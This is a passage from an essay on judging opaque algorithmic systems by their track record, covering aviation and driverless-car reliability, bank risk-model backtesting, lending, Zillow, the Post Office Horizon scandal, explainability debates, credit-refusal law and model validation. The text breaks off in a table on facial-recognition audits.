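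A warehouse can scan 30,000 labels in a few days, but some systems have to be far more reliable than a record of that size could show. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This requirement is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

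They assume that failures occur at a constant rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about what the rate is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the software survives another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. Testers would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to give it even odds of lasting another billion.

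Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less over time. In data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving the ones that rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the record from before the fix may not apply to the repaired program.

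*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) did similar arithmetic for driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same cars would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years, to show that their death rate was 20 percent lower than human drivers', with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

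Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison of death rates. But Waymo's figures also imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 under its benchmark for human drivers, a gap much too large to be luck. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles is for detecting a small improvement in a very rare outcome, and detecting a large improvement in a more frequent one takes far fewer miles. Serious injuries are therefore a useful early measure, provided that a car that avoids them also avoids deaths.

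The figures come from Waymo itself, although it publishes the data behind them and its methods have passed peer review. According to Quartz (2026), analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, so the record is weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, and the contributor thinks the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The objection is fair, but Littlewood and Strigini had found that for extreme reliability the driving, or its equivalent, adds very little. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that software has even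 odds of lasting a million hours, an observer must have more or less believed it beforehand. That belief needs grounds other than the record, such as knowledge of how engineers designed the software, which the users of an opaque system don't have.

### Back-testing a bank's risk model

Banks' models of trading losses are easier to test, because losses should exceed even a correct model's limit a few times a year. A value-at-risk model sets this limit so that the bank's losses should exceed it on only a small share of days, here 1 in 100. If the limit is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million that day, that is a breach. A correct model should average 2.5 breaches over 250 trading days, or about a year.

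The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, divides the results into a green zone of 0 to 4 breaches, an amber zone of 5 to 9 and a red zone of 10 or more. If breaches are independent, the chance of exactly k of them in 250 days follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250, and p is the chance of a breach on any one day. That chance is 0.01 for a correct model and 0.02 for one whose losses breach the limit twice as often as claimed.

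| Breaches in 250 days | Correct model | Model with twice the claimed breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 1 | 20.5 percent | 3.3 percent |
| 2 | 25.7 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 3 | 21.5 percent | 14.0 percent |
| 4 | 13.4 percent | 17.7 percent |
| **Green zone (0 to 4)** | 89.2 percent | 43.9 percent |
| **Amber zone (5 to 9)** | 10.8 percent | 53.1 percent |
| **Red zone (10 or more)** | under 0.1 percent | 3.0 percent |

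A correct model therefore leaves the green zone about 11 percent of the time, while the faulty one stays in it about 44 percent of the time. Moving the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. If supervisors rejected every model with three or more breaches, they would pass only 12 percent of the faulty models but reject 46 percent of the correct ones. This is why the Basel Committee has an amber zone, where supervisors should look at further information about the model before acting.

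A longer record would help. Over 1,000 days, a supervisor who rejected models with 15 or more breaches would reject about 8 percent of correct models and pass about 10 percent of the faulty ones. But 1,000 trading days are about four years, and by then the bank's positions and the markets will have changed, so the oldest results are weaker evidence of the model's accuracy today. The calculation also assumes that breaches are independent, but they tend to cluster during market panics. Counting breaches also leaves out their size, so a loss of $11 million and a loss of $500 million each count as one breach of a $10 million limit.

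The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets out the current international requirements. A bank compares the model's daily limit with the bank's actual result and with the result it would have had if its positions had not changed since the previous evening. It counts the breaches for each comparison over 12 months and uses the higher number. A day with missing data normally counts as a breach. The supervisor multiplies the model's capital requirement by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.7 to 1.92 in the amber zone and by 2 in the red zone, where it may also forbid the model.

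Each trading desk is tested separately and must switch to a standard formula if it has more than 12 breaches at the 99 percent level or more than 30 at the 97.5 percent level. The test is lenient, since a model with twice the claimed breaches would stay within the limit of 12 more than 99 percent of the time. Desks must also pass a check that the model's daily profits and losses match those from the bank's own valuations.

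Countries apply these standards through their own rules. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes an American proposal from March 2026 that would make a standard formula the default. Banks could use their own models only with supervisory approval, and the models would have to be robust enough for each trading desk that used them.

### Lenders see only the loans they made

A bank learns what its traders lost every evening, but a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a lender uses a credit score to accept 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of them, or 5 percent, default. The record would be the same whether 6 percent or 40 percent of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted. The score has separated good borrowers from bad ones very well if the figure is 40 percent, but hardly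 at all if it is 6 percent.

Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, an estimate of how refused applicants would have behaved. One common method assumes they would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same data. That assumption fails if loan officers refused people for reasons missing from the data. For instance, an officer might have spotted a forged payslip and refused an applicant whose recorded data looked fine.

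Jonathan Banasik, John Crook and Lyn Thomas measured the effect in 2003 with unusual data that included the repayment records of people a lender would normally have refused. Leaving these people out made little difference to the model's accuracy at the lender's usual cut-off. But when the researchers built models from only the safest applicants and tested them on similarly safe people, as a very selective bank would have to, the tests could greatly overstate the models' accuracy.

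A lender can get the missing evidence by accepting a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. If it lends to 100 of the 400 and 20 default, the default rate for all 400 would probably be between 13 and 29 percent. At a profit of $100 on each repaid loan and a loss of $1,000 on each default, these 100 loans would cost the lender $12,000.

### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, had published estimates of house values for years before it started buying houses in 2018. It used its pricing models to decide what to offer, and planned to repair the houses and resell them within months. In November 2021, having just written down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter, it announced that it would close the home-buying business and cut about 25% of its staff. The business lost about $881 million that year.

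This is an example of distribution shift, a change in the cases a system handles, after which its past performance no longer predicts its future performance. House prices rose unusually fast in early 2021, and growth slowed later in the year. Suppose Zillow pays $300,000 for a house, expects to spend $15,000 on repairs and selling, and forecasts a resale price of $318,000, for a profit of $3,000. If the house sells for $303,000, less than 5 percent below the forecast, Zillow loses $12,000.

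Sellers probably made the problem worse. An owner who knows the cellar is damp will accept an offer that ignores it, while an owner whose house is undervalued will refuse. Zillow could therefore have valued houses correctly on average and still overpaid for the ones it bought. Before 2008, the rating agencies likewise relied on their record with company bonds when rating a different population of securities.

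People disagree about how much of the loss the models caused. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Zillow had deliberately raised its offers so that it could buy more houses. Its rival Opendoor, which also used pricing software, stayed in the market.

Zillow could have seen some of the trouble earlier if it had tracked forecast errors separately for the houses it bought and tested its models on data from 2006, when an earlier boom was ending. It was also buying houses faster than it sold them, and slower buying would have given it time to learn from the results. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought about 9,700 houses and sold about 3,000, so it did not yet know how well it had priced most of its purchases.

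### When a prediction changes the outcome

A lender that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, and the higher payments may then push her into default. Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of this kind of forecast in 2020, which they called performative prediction.

Suppose 4 percent of a group of borrowers would default if the lender treated them as riskless, and each percentage point of predicted default adds half a point of actual default through higher interest:

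actual default rate = 4 + 0.5 × predicted default rate

If the lender predicts that 4 percent of borrowers will default, 6 percent do. It raises its prediction to 6 percent, and 7 percent default. After several more rounds, the prediction settles at 8 percent, and 8 percent default. The back-test is now perfect, although half of the defaults happen only because of the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles in this way if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions. In this example, both rates would keep rising if each percentage point of predicted default added more than one point of actual default.

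Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined a similar loop in policing in 2016. They ran a published crime-prediction algorithm on police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent patrols mainly to neighbourhoods where police had already recorded many offences, although estimates based on a national survey suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread across the city. When they simulated patrols that found additional offences in the targeted areas, the algorithm's forecasts for those areas rose further. The simulation shows how such a loop can arise, but not how strong it is in a real police force.

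The survey could reveal a fault that police records could not because, unlike the records, people's answers don't depend on where the police patrol. A lender could get comparable evidence by offering some randomly chosen borrowers a lower interest rate than their scores call for, and checking whether fewer of them default.

### Horizon and the missing money

From 1999, the British Post Office installed Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. If Horizon showed more cash than a branch had, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, responsible for the difference. The record therefore showed a software error as a person's debt or theft. Many sub-postmasters made up the shortfall with their own money, so the accounts then balanced and showed no sign of an error.

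Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. The law made it hard for defendants to challenge the data. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer had been working properly before using its records as evidence. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer works properly unless there is evidence otherwise. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

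A presumption of this kind can do great harm even if the software is nearly always right. Suppose 12,000 branches close their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall in 1 of every 1,000 accounts. Then 99.9 percent of accounts are free of such errors, but the software still creates 144 false shortfalls a year. If theft and honest mistakes cause another 144, half of the sub-postmasters with a shortfall have lost no money. A court therefore needs to know what share of shortfalls the software causes, which can be much higher than the share of accounts it gets wrong.

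In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause shortfalls, and that its original version was far from robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by legislation in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether to change the presumption about computer evidence. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report that July. He reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal, and concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that its data was always accurate.

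Anyone who compared Fujitsu's internal logs of known errors with the disputed accounts would have found the fault. The Post Office could also have checked whether shortfalls became more common in each branch after it installed Horizon. Sub-postmasters could not easily make such comparisons, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having problems.

### When everyone uses the same model

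Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 good applicant in 100,000 is refused by all five. If they all use the same score with the same cut-off, 1 in 10 is refused by all five, though each lender's own record is the same in both cases.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that such a monoculture can make decisions worse overall even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaced. In a simplified version, two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good, and chance decides which firm picks first.

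| Where the good applicant ranks | Each firm's own recruiter | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60 percent | 65 percent |
| Second | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Last | 20 percent | 15 percent |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two applicants, and the good one is among them 85 percent of the time. If each uses its own recruiter, the firm that picks first hires her 60 percent of the time. In the remaining 40 percent of cases, the second firm's recruiter has a 70 percent chance of preferring her to the other applicant left, which adds 28 percentage points. One of the two firms therefore hires her 88 percent of the time, because a second recruiter, unlike a second copy of the algorithm, can correct the first one's mistake.

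Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter, though. Switching from a recruiter to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant from 44 to 47.5 percent if the other firm uses a recruiter, and from 42.25 to 42.5 percent if the other firm already uses the algorithm.

Separate products can also fail on the same inputs. In 2023, Connor Toups and colleagues compared commercial systems for tasks such as recognising images and speech. They found that all the systems available for a task failed on the same input more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. Improving individual systems rarely made these shared failures less common.

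Detecting a monoculture in lending requires matching several lenders' decisions on the same applicants, then comparing how many applicants all of them refused with how many they would all refuse if they decided independently. Some applicants are bad risks whom every lender should refuse, so the comparison has to be among people with similar chances of repaying. A single lender doesn't have the data for this, but a supervisor could collect it.

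## Is reliability enough, or must the reasoning be explained?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs in arguing that medicine should judge opaque algorithms by tested results. Engineers can justify a bridge's design by explaining it because they understand the causes at work. Doctors often don't understand how a treatment works, so London thinks a careful trial is usually better evidence for the treatment than the theory behind it.

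Doctors have also relied on theories that turned out to be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of trials to show that they were wrong. London concludes that a hospital that chooses a less accurate program because it is easier to explain puts patients at risk of missed diagnoses. He would still limit each program to the task researchers have tested it on, compare it with current care in a trial and recheck it as conditions change. Few credit scores or recommendation feeds have passed tests like these, so his argument is weaker for them than for aspirin.

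### Evidence from outside the algorithm

Durán and Formanek note that a computer simulation can run through more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. If people had to check every step before they could justifiably believe the result, nobody could justifiably believe any large simulation. Durán and Formanek instead propose computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, even if she can't follow that process. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program against its specification and against the world, from testing whether results hold up when assumptions change, from the past successes and failures of the same methods, and from expert knowledge.

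Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends this to machine learning. He treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A good track record is evidence of this propensity but doesn't establish it. Durán also asks whether the developers built accepted scientific knowledge into the algorithm, and whether other researchers have tested and debated its outputs.

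Durán's main example of accuracy without justification is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photos, roughly 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The network achieved an AUC of 0.954, which means that, given one random photo from each group, it would rate the criminal's photo as more criminal about 95 percent of the time. Durán treats the figure as the share of faces classified correctly, which is not quite the same. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about what guessing would achieve. They took this as a sign that the network had not merely memorised the photos.

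Durán still sees no justification for calling anyone a criminal on this basis. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to anything researchers know about them. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West pointed out that the network may simply have learned to detect a slight smile, since the non-criminals' photos came from the web, where people tend to post flattering pictures of themselves. A smile detector would have passed the test with random labels, because shuffling the labels also breaks any link between smiling and the label.

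London and Durán seem to disagree about how much theory a reliable method needs, since aspirin was used for decades with little theory behind it. But Durán accepts that an output with no theoretical basis can become justified later, for example through clinical trials. A harder problem for his account is that he gives no rule for weighing one kind of evidence against another, and admits that people cannot always access the evidence. OQ, the woman whose German lender refused her a loan, could see neither the weights behind her score nor how SCHUFA had tested it.

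### Reliable for which cases?

In 1998, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised an objection to reliabilism in general, which philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose a man looks out of the window, sees a tree and comes to believe that there is a maple nearby. His process could be described as using his eyesight, looking through glass or identifying a tree by its leaves. Each description covers a different class of beliefs, and the share of true beliefs differs between classes. The process therefore has no single reliability until somebody says which class counts.

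Suppose a hospital's program has read 10,000 scans and got 95 percent right. It was right on 97 percent of the 9,000 scans from the main scanner, but on only 77 percent of the 1,000 from a portable one. The next patient is a child scanned with the portable machine. The program has read only 40 portable scans of children and got 28 right, or 70 percent. With so few cases, its long-run accuracy on such scans could plausibly be between about 55 and 82 percent. This leaves the hospital with a precise overall figure that may not apply to this child and a more relevant one that is too uncertain to be much use.

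Defenders of reliabilism have replied in several ways. Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the evidence a belief rests on determines the relevant class. Michael Bishop argued in 2010 that rival theories of justification need an answer to the same question, so the question gives no reason to prefer them. London's proposal to approve a program only for tested uses is a practical answer, because it fixes the class in advance.

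But somebody has to decide how finely to divide the cases, which requires some idea of what affects the program. For example, according to Durán, Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to those of local doctors. He suggests that it may have been reliable only locally. Disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that the system was wrong, and Durán also notes reports that IBM had exaggerated its abilities.

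### Using a model people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that people must give up accuracy to get an explanation, though much of this argument assumes it. She writes that complex methods often predict no better than simple ones when the data consist of meaningful items, such as age and number of past offences. She recommends interpretable models, which developers restrict to a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard.

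One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret and requires more than 130 items of information. A model with three rules, which uses only age and number of past crimes, is about equally accurate. It also gives clerks far fewer chances to make a mistake. If they mistype 1 percent of entries, independently of each other, the share of 130-item questionnaires with at least one error is

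1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73

or nearly three in four.

Being able to read a model may also help people make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by looking at what the models had learned, which exposed false assumptions and errors in the data.

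Rudin objects even more strongly to using a second model to explain a black box after the fact. This explanation can only approximate the original, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. It may also reach the same predictions from different inputs. A model could imitate COMPAS fairly well by using race, even if COMPAS itself used only age and criminal history, because both are correlated with race.

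Methods for explaining an algorithm's predictions can give conflicting results. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that popular methods often identified different inputs as most important to the same prediction, and that the practitioners they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the methods.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations are still useful, because they can give doctors a working understanding of a system and help them justify decisions based on it. A rough explanation may be enough for a doctor who wants to know what to examine next. It is less suitable for a defendant who wants to show that the program treated him wrongly, because his case may be one where the explanation is false.

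Rudin's evidence is strongest for data in tables, which includes most credit data. In 2018, FICO held a competition that asked teams to build a black-box model of credit risk and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes. Her case is weaker for images and free text, where she says only that developers can add some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid simple models, since few customers would pay per use for a model made of three rules they could apply themselves.

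### What an accurate system may still owe people

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that rated him a high risk. Loomis appealed, partly because the tool's method was secret and he could not challenge its accuracy. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016. Even if COMPAS had been right about 99 defendants in 100, Loomis could not have checked whether it was wrong about him.

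Some philosophers think people in his position are owed reasons however accurate the system is. Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people need explanations to look after their own interests, by working out how to get a better decision next time and by holding the decision-maker responsible for mistakes. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* adds an argument about courts and the police. Citizens have no alternative to these institutions, so a trustworthy institution must also give them good reason to believe that it is competent and responds to their needs. An opaque algorithm can deprive them of that reason even when it is fair and more accurate than a judge.

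A defendant can challenge a judge's stated reason on appeal, whether or not it was the judge's real motive, and the court can overturn the decision if the reason is legally wrong. Loomis had only a risk rating, with no stated reason for it that he could challenge. This difference remains even if judges are opaque too, as defenders of reliability can argue from the experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues.

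### Do explanations help people know when to follow?

Explanations might also improve decisions directly, by showing users when a system is wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 people, published in 2021. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, which used two features of each apartment for some participants and eight for others. Within each group, only some participants could see how much each feature added to the price.

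People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it more closely when it was right. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes. For example, the model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it raised its estimate for every bathroom. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded people. Pointing out what was unusual about an apartment helped people correct these mistakes.

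In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had roughly 1,600 people judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answer questions from a law school entrance test. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that people and AI could correct each other's mistakes. The AI got about 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the law questions right. People were more accurate when they saw the AI's answers and stated confidence, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

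Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found no significant difference in how well people and AI performed together, whether or not the AI explained its answers. Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis reviewed 90 studies in 2025 and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. If explanations raise trust without making people more accurate, some of that added trust is probably misplaced.

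There are exceptions. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when following the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. Anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by seeing whether it hits a wall, but a list of the factors behind a credit score can't be checked that way, because the borrower's future payments haven't happened yet.

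### What lenders have to tell applicants

Credit law gives applicants a right to reasons whether or not this improves predictions. Cohen's *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* explains that an American lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses her, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. It cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score, but it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that hers was too short.

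The reasons a lender states must also be the real ones. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (July 2026) advised a bank not to write "insufficient income" as its reason for refusing a mortgage. The applicant's current income was sufficient, and the bank had refused her because it could not tell whether that income would continue.

With a scorecard, the lender can find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each item with an average. The official commentary on the rule allows at least two choices, the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant has one missed payment, a one-year-old account and half of her credit limits in use. On the toy scorecard from earlier, she scores 60 points, and the pass mark is 100.

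| Item | Her points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 45 | 28 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 30 | 35 | 34 |

She falls furthest behind people near the pass mark on missed payments, by 25 points, but furthest behind applicants as a whole on the age of her account, by 20 points. Both correctly explain why she failed, even though the scorecard is completely transparent. Only the first shows what would have changed the decision, because with no missed payments she would have had 100 points and passed, while even an account more than ten years old would have brought her only to 90.

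In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes these rules, told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew this circular and a related one on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal notice, CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute their content, and according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

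Regulation B, which remains in force, requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB amended it in 2026, with effect from 21 July, but Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) does not list refusal notices among the three principal changes. An applicant can therefore still demand the reasons for her own refusal, but one of the changes removed the provisions that supported claims over practices with unequal effects on protected groups.

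Colorado plans to go further from January 2027. A consumer who gets an adverse decision could ask to see the personal data behind it, correct mistakes and request a human review where commercially reasonable. However, a federal court has temporarily restricted enforcement, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

In the European Union, the right to an explanation depends on whether the decision was automated. The Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's score as a decision in itself, which brought it under the data protection rules on automated decisions. Those rules entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this phrase means in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the firm's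 automated credit assessment.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of how the firm had actually used her data to reach the result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, as in the toy example of the applicant with no missed payments, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. A company can therefore no longer withhold an explanation just by calling its method secret, as SCHUFA tried to do with OQ.

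### What an explanation adds to a record

A lender with an excellent record may still refuse an applicant over a missed payment that belongs to another person with a similar name. The error would hardly affect the lender's overall accuracy, and its staff have little reason to look for it. If the refusal notice names the missed payment, the applicant can show that it isn't hers.

An explanation can also reveal that good results depend on conditions that are about to change. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One learned that asthma lowers the risk. The rule was accurate for past patients because hospitals had sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered these patients' risk. The researchers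 noticed the problem in a model they could read. They had rejected a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody could see.

London draws a different lesson from this case, arguing that the prediction was right about deaths under existing care and that the mistake would have been to use it for an untested decision. A proper trial of that decision should have revealed the danger, but only after putting patients with asthma at risk. Reading the rule took little effort, though it helped only because doctors knew how hospitals treat asthma. Similarly, a borrower can draw on knowledge her lender lacks when the stated reason for a refusal is one of her own payments.

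## How are narrow systems audited, and how well does it work?

A refused applicant who learns the reason may find a mistake in her own file, but she can't tell from one refusal whether the lender's model is also wrong about thousands of other people. Finding that out requires comparing many cases against a stated standard, as auditors do, and they can do this without being able to explain the system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) treats auditability as separate from explainability and dependent on things such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs.

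A company's own staff can see the code and data, but they may go easy on their employer, and outsiders rarely learn the results. Outside auditors are more independent but may not get the data they need. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) also describes this trade-off.

### A bank validates its own scorecard

Banks audit their own models through a process called model validation. From 2011 until April 2026, American banks followed the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). Regulators then replaced it with the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, which is shorter and has the same title. Under both, a bank should examine a model's design, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it.

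Suppose a bank uses the toy scorecard from earlier, in which every 20 points double the odds of repaying, for car loans. A validator who did not build the card first checks its conceptual soundness. An applicant who uses 29 percent of her credit limits gets 40 points, while one who uses 31 percent gets 30. That 10-point difference lowers the odds of repaying by about 30 percent. The validator checks whether past borrowers on either side of the line differed by nearly that much, because a large change in output after a small change in input can be a sign of an unstable model. She also checks whose records were used to build the card, because points based on credit-card customers may not suit car buyers.

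Nobody can check a large machine-learning model item by item like this. SR 26-2 says that comparing such a model with others, or measuring how much each input matters, may be more practical than examining the theory behind it.

Next comes outcomes analysis. Suppose the bank has made 1,000 loans at each of three scores:

| Points | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 118 |
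| 120 | 48 | 66 |
| 140 | 24 | 35 |

The card ranks borrowers correctly, but 219 of them defaulted, 34 percent more than the 163 predicted. The gap is probably not due to chance, because defaults among borrowers with 120 points would usually fall within about 13 of the prediction, and they were 18 above it. A validator who tested only the ranking would have passed the card, which is one reason the 2011 guidance recommends several tests. If a repaid loan earns the bank $100 and a default costs it $1,000, the bank would have expected to break even on borrowers with 100 points but would have lost $29,800 on them.

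A car loan can run for five years, so the bank also needs earlier signs of trouble, such as the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months. The 2011 guidance recommends such early warnings in addition to a full back-test.

Ongoing monitoring includes tracking overrides. Suppose loan officers override the card to approve 200 applicants who scored below 100 points, and only 12 of them default. The odds of repayment in this group are nearly 16 to 1, better than the bank needs. If overrides keep improving results like this, the card probably omits something the officers know, and the bank should revise it.

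The validator can also benchmark the card against a credit bureau's score. Agreement between the two is evidence that the card is sound, but only weak evidence if both rely on the same bureau data.

This work is wasted if the bank ignores the findings. Both texts therefore call for "effective challenge", which under SR 11-7 depends on incentives, competence and influence. Many of the quants who criticised the Gaussian copula had the competence but lacked the influence to replace it.

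A bank can also validate a model only superficially. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new value-at-risk model that roughly halved the reported risk of a portfolio of credit derivatives. The portfolio later lost about $6 billion. The bank's inquiry found that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeller had meant to use their average. It also found that pressure to approve the model quickly may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook its flaws.

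### The lighter guidance of 2026

SR 11-7 was also guidance, but it referred to banks meeting "supervisory expectations". Regulators now promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. They expect the text to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, as its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also states.

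The contents are also looser. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the timing vary with the model. SR 11-7 also called for validators who generally had no part in developing or using the model. SR 26-2 still asks for independent challengers but treats the rigour of a validation as more important than the validators' position in the organisation. It excludes generative AI, but regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

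There is a case for the change, because a small bank with three simple models doesn't need the procedures of a large one. But validators may lose influence. A validator who wanted to stop a profitable model could once warn her managers that examiners would object to it, and that warning is now weaker.

A bank can validate a model it buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret, by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes. It could draw up the table of defaults above without knowing any of the model's weights.

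### Testing from outside

Outsiders can submit pairs of test cases that differ in only one respect. For example, an auditor might file two loan applications with the same income, debts and payment history but different ages. If the lender accepts one and refuses the other, age is the likely cause. But this method can miss indirect discrimination. If a lender never asks about sex but marks down part-time workers, it would treat a man and a woman with identical jobs alike, even if most part-time workers are women. The method is also hard to use on real lenders, because an invented borrower has no file at a credit bureau.

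Software that anyone can send data to is easier to test. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested whether three companies' programs could correctly identify people's sex from 1,270 photos of members of parliament. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test some months after the results came out and added two companies.

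| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
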